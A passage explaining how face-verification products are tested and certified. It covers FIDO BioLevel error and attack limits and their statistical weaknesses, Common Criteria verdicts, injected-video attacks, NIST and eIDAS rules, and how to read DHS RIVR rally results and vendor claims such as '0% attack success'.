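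The number in a BioLevel indicates the attack limit, and the plus sign indicates a larger and stricter licit test. One passage of the requirements differs from the table, giving FAR limits of 1% for BioLevels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for 2 and 2+. The table must be right, because the 25 people tested at BioLevel 2 form only 300 pairs, far too few to support a FAR of 0.01%.

The attack test is the same size at every level. It covers 15 people and 14 instrument species, six from level A and eight from level B, which take more time and skill to make. Every species has to meet the limit separately. The identity verification programme also caps the rate over all attacks together at 4%, so a product can't pass with every species just under 7%.

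The vendor chooses the threshold, but the laboratory must keep it fixed, and the system has to meet the limits for FAR, FRR and IAPAR at that same threshold.

The invented system shows why this rule matters. It fails at both threshold settings, but a report that mixed results from the two could make it appear to pass. At the looser threshold, its FAR of 0.094% is well within BioLevel 2's limit of 1%, and its IAPAR for screen videos is within the limit of 7%. Its FRR also passes, because 7 rejections in 160 give an 80% confidence interval with an upper end of about 6%, and the limit is 7%. But BioLevels 1 and 2 also require the vendor to attest, from its own test data, to a FAR of at most 1 in 10,000 with an FRR of at most 5%. The laboratory then checks that its own average FAR is no higher than the vendor's figure, and 0.094% is more than nine times the highest figure the vendor may attest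 to. At the stricter threshold, the FAR falls to zero, but the FRR is 10% even before counting the detector's errors.

The check on the vendor's claim is weak. If the laboratory compares ten transactions from each of 25 people with everyone else's references, it makes 6,000 comparisons. A single false accept would give a FAR of 0.017% and contradict the claim. But the comparisons involve only 300 pairs of people, and finding no false accepts among them is compatible with a true FAR of about 0.5%, even at the 80% confidence that the FIDO Alliance uses.

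The licit and attack halves also differ in whether they allow for sampling error. For FAR and FRR, the upper confidence limit must be below the pass mark. In the FIDO Alliance's simulation of a 245-person test, a system could make at most 23 false accepts in 298,900 comparisons, or about 1 in 13,000, to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. For IAPAR, only the measured rate has to meet the pass mark.

Vendors need a true IAPAR well below the limit to pass reliably. Suppose the laboratory presents each species ten times per person, or 150 times in total, so that the 7% limit allows 10 successful attacks. If presentations were independent, a product with a true IAPAR of 5% for every species would pass any one species 87% of the time, but all 14 only about 14% of the time. At a true rate of 3%, it would pass all 14 more than 90% of the time. The FIDO Alliance says it set its limits assuming that vendors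 would aim for much stricter ones.

The attack limits used to be much looser. A January 2018 draft required a success rate below 20% for five of six level A species and three of four level B species, and below 50% for the other two. A product could have passed even if those two species succeeded almost half the time. The FIDO Alliance changed the limit to 7% in August 2020, then introduced two levels in September 2021, with limits of 15% and 7%. That month it also raised the number of level B species from six to eight and cut the number of people in the attack test from 25 to 15. The test now covers more kinds of attack but provides less evidence of how success varies between the people targeted.

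An optional demographic addition requires 245 people and an FRR below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three ranges of skin tone. It sets no limit on FAR or IAPAR by group, so it wouldn't reveal the large differences in FMR that NIST found between groups.

### What a clean result from 15 people supports

When none of the 150 presentations of a species succeeds, the 95% confidence upper limit on the true IAPAR is 2% if the presentations are independent, or 18% if the result depends only on whose face the instrument copied.

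The FIDO Alliance counts people instead of transactions for false rejects, so a test of 25 people with no errors has an 80% upper confidence limit of 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% pass mark. The same calculation for 15 people with no successful attacks gives 1.61/15, or 10.7%. That meets the 15% limit but not the 7% one, which would take 23 people. The scheme still awards the 7% level because it doesn't apply a confidence limit to IAPAR.

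Pooling results across species does not help much. The 2,100 presentations still use copies of only 15 faces, so zero successes may not justify a limit of 3/2,100, or 0.14%. That figure would also apply only to an attacker who picked among the 14 species at random.

A result with no successful attacks still makes it unlikely that any of the tested attack species, made and presented as this laboratory did it, would succeed against most users. It doesn't show that their success rate is zero, and an untested species could work every time.

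### When one repeatable attack is enough to fail

The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, and ISO/IEC 19989 applies them to biometric systems. Evaluators test a product against a claim that it resists attackers up to a certain strength. They look for a way to defeat it and rate the effort required, considering the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that an attacker would need. If an attack within the claimed range works and the evaluator can repeat it, the product fails, however many other attacks it stops. An attack that takes more effort than the claim covers doesn't count as a failure.

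A hypothetical product stops every presentation of 13 species and accepts 9 of 150 presentations of the fourteenth. Its worst IAPAR is 6% and its pooled rate is 0.4%, so it meets the attack limits of every FIDO level. A Common Criteria evaluator would fail it after finding that it repeatedly accepted the fourteenth species at an effort within the claimed range.

A good argument for the stricter verdict is that attackers who learn which species works will use it. They can also often try again. The FIDO Alliance allows identity verification products up to five transactions before they must stop. If tries were independent, an attack that works 6% of the time would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

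A rate, however, is more useful for comparing products and estimating losses. The Common Criteria verdict also depends heavily on the evaluators. A pass may mean that the product is strong or that the team missed an attack that works, and the verdict has no confidence interval. Whether an attack is "repeatable" is also partly a matter of judgement, because one that succeeds once in 200 tries may recur but have no practical use. An operator with a lot to lose would benefit from asking for both a rate and a verdict.

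For Common Criteria evaluations, ISO/IEC 19989 covers recognition performance in its second part and attack detection in its third. The two sets of results don't automatically describe the same configuration, so a reader should check that they do.

### Injected video

A video that an attacker feeds into the software behind the camera never passes in front of the lens, so it has no trace of paper, screen or silicone for an attack detector to find. Success depends on whether the attacker can replace the camera's data. That is largely a matter of software security, and testing it takes different skills and equipment, so injection has its own test documents, such as CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification on detecting injected biometric data. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reports that more independent laboratories are becoming qualified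 to do standards-based assessments. The FIDO Alliance requires much less for identity verification products. The vendor must document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation without having to try an attack. One protection is to project coloured light onto the face in a random order, which a video prepared in advance won't reflect correctly. A deepfake shown to the camera on a screen is a presentation attack, and FIDO laboratories have included such videos since 2023, but the IAPAR doesn't cover the same deepfake when it is injected behind the camera.

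### Rules for online services

Some requirements apply to the service that uses face verification rather than to the product itself. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's rules for logging in to US government systems over a network. It replaced the 2017 edition in July 2025. It defines three levels of assurance, and the upper two require two distinct factors, for example a face and a cryptographic key stored on a phone.

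Because of the second factor, someone with a good photo of the account holder would also need the phone, so the IAPAR is closer to the chance that a thief who already has the phone gets in. The guidelines have separate rules on limiting repeated attempts, which also matter for such a thief. They don't cover physical access, so they set no pass mark for an office door.

The EU's eIDAS regulation governs electronic identification and trust services. Qualified trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, must verify their customers' identities. They have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules from ETSI, a European standards body, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the matcher's performance in the licit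 scenario.

A provider that buys its matcher from one company and its attack detector from another could have a good report on each without anyone having tested them together. The product version and threshold in each report should match those in the live service, and the FRR should include genuine users the detector rejects.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, or RIVR. The first rally, in 2025, ran separate tracks for matching selfies to identity documents, checking documents and detecting presentation attacks. Each track had minimum requirements and stricter goals.

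Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the matching track had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum requirements and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three vendors had FNMRs above 50%.

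The "spoof attacks" in that headline are comparisons between people of similar demographics. They involve no photo or mask, so they belong to the licit scenario. The median system's FMR was still 11 times higher on these comparisons than on random pairs, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable results. The company Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%, against an overall FMR below 0.01%.

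The attack track tested 12 passive detectors, which judged pictures taken beforehand, and six active ones, which real users tried out. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three systems whose makers have identified themselves:

| System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
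| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

Eight of the 12 passive detectors met at least the minimum requirement for live users, but only Paravision's met the one for attacks. A buyer who looked only at the results for live users would have found eight acceptable passive products, seven of which let through too many attacks.

The rally didn't require one complete system to pass both tests at one threshold. Paravision also met the goals in the matching track, but its results don't include an IAPAR. If the matcher and detector ran in series, the APCER of 1.7% would be an upper limit on the IAPAR for attacks like those in the rally.

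The second rally, RIVR-2, opened for applications in stages during 2026, so buyers have to rely on the 2025 results. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, October 2026) reports that the department had set benchmarks for document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and deepfake detection, using harder datasets. The department plans to publish vendors' names with the results from RIVR-3 onwards. This should correct a bias in what the public can learn, because vendors in the first rally appeared under code names, and those with good results had more reason to identify themselves.

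### Reading a claim of "0% attack success"

The zero in Identy.io's press release about the rally, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), is an APCER, so it describes the attack detector, although "attack acceptance" sounds like an IAPAR. It is still good evidence about the detector, because an attack that the detector stops can't go on to match anyone.

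The company says that no attack from any of three classes got through, including class C, which requires specialised resources. A class is a range of difficulty and can contain many species, so a buyer still needs to know which species were tested, and with how many people and presentations for each. Without those numbers, the buyer can't work out how high the true rate of successful attacks might be.

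Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Identy.io missed the requirement on live users, with a BPCER of 6% against a limit of 5%. If the invented system used a detector with that BPCER in series, its FRR would be 7.8%, which is above even the FIDO Alliance's loosest limit. The zero result on attacks is still useful, since a bank might gladly accept more rejections in return for fewer successful attacks. But the two figures should be reported together, because the effect on live users is otherwise easy to miss.

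The release also describes Identy.io as the only one of "all 18 vendors" to reach zero. But the six active systems were tested with live users and the 12 passive ones with stored samples, so Identy.io's result can be fairly compared only with those of the other five active systems.

A certificate often leaves out the rates measured in testing. The FIDO Alliance records the level a product reached and the limit for that level, so a phone with a worst IAPAR of 7% and one with 0% can both be certified at BioLevel 2. The laboratory documents the actual rates, and a large customer can ask the vendor for them. The customer should also check that the certificate covers the version on sale and, for identity verification, the type of reference image the customer will use, since the scheme tests photographed documents and electronic images separately.

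FIDO certificates also state the environment in which the laboratory tested the product. The requirements say that laboratories won't necessarily test environments that only raise the FRR, because these inconvenience users without letting intruders in. A certified product could therefore reject many of its owners in the dark, where most of the commercial detectors Howard and colleagues tested did badly.
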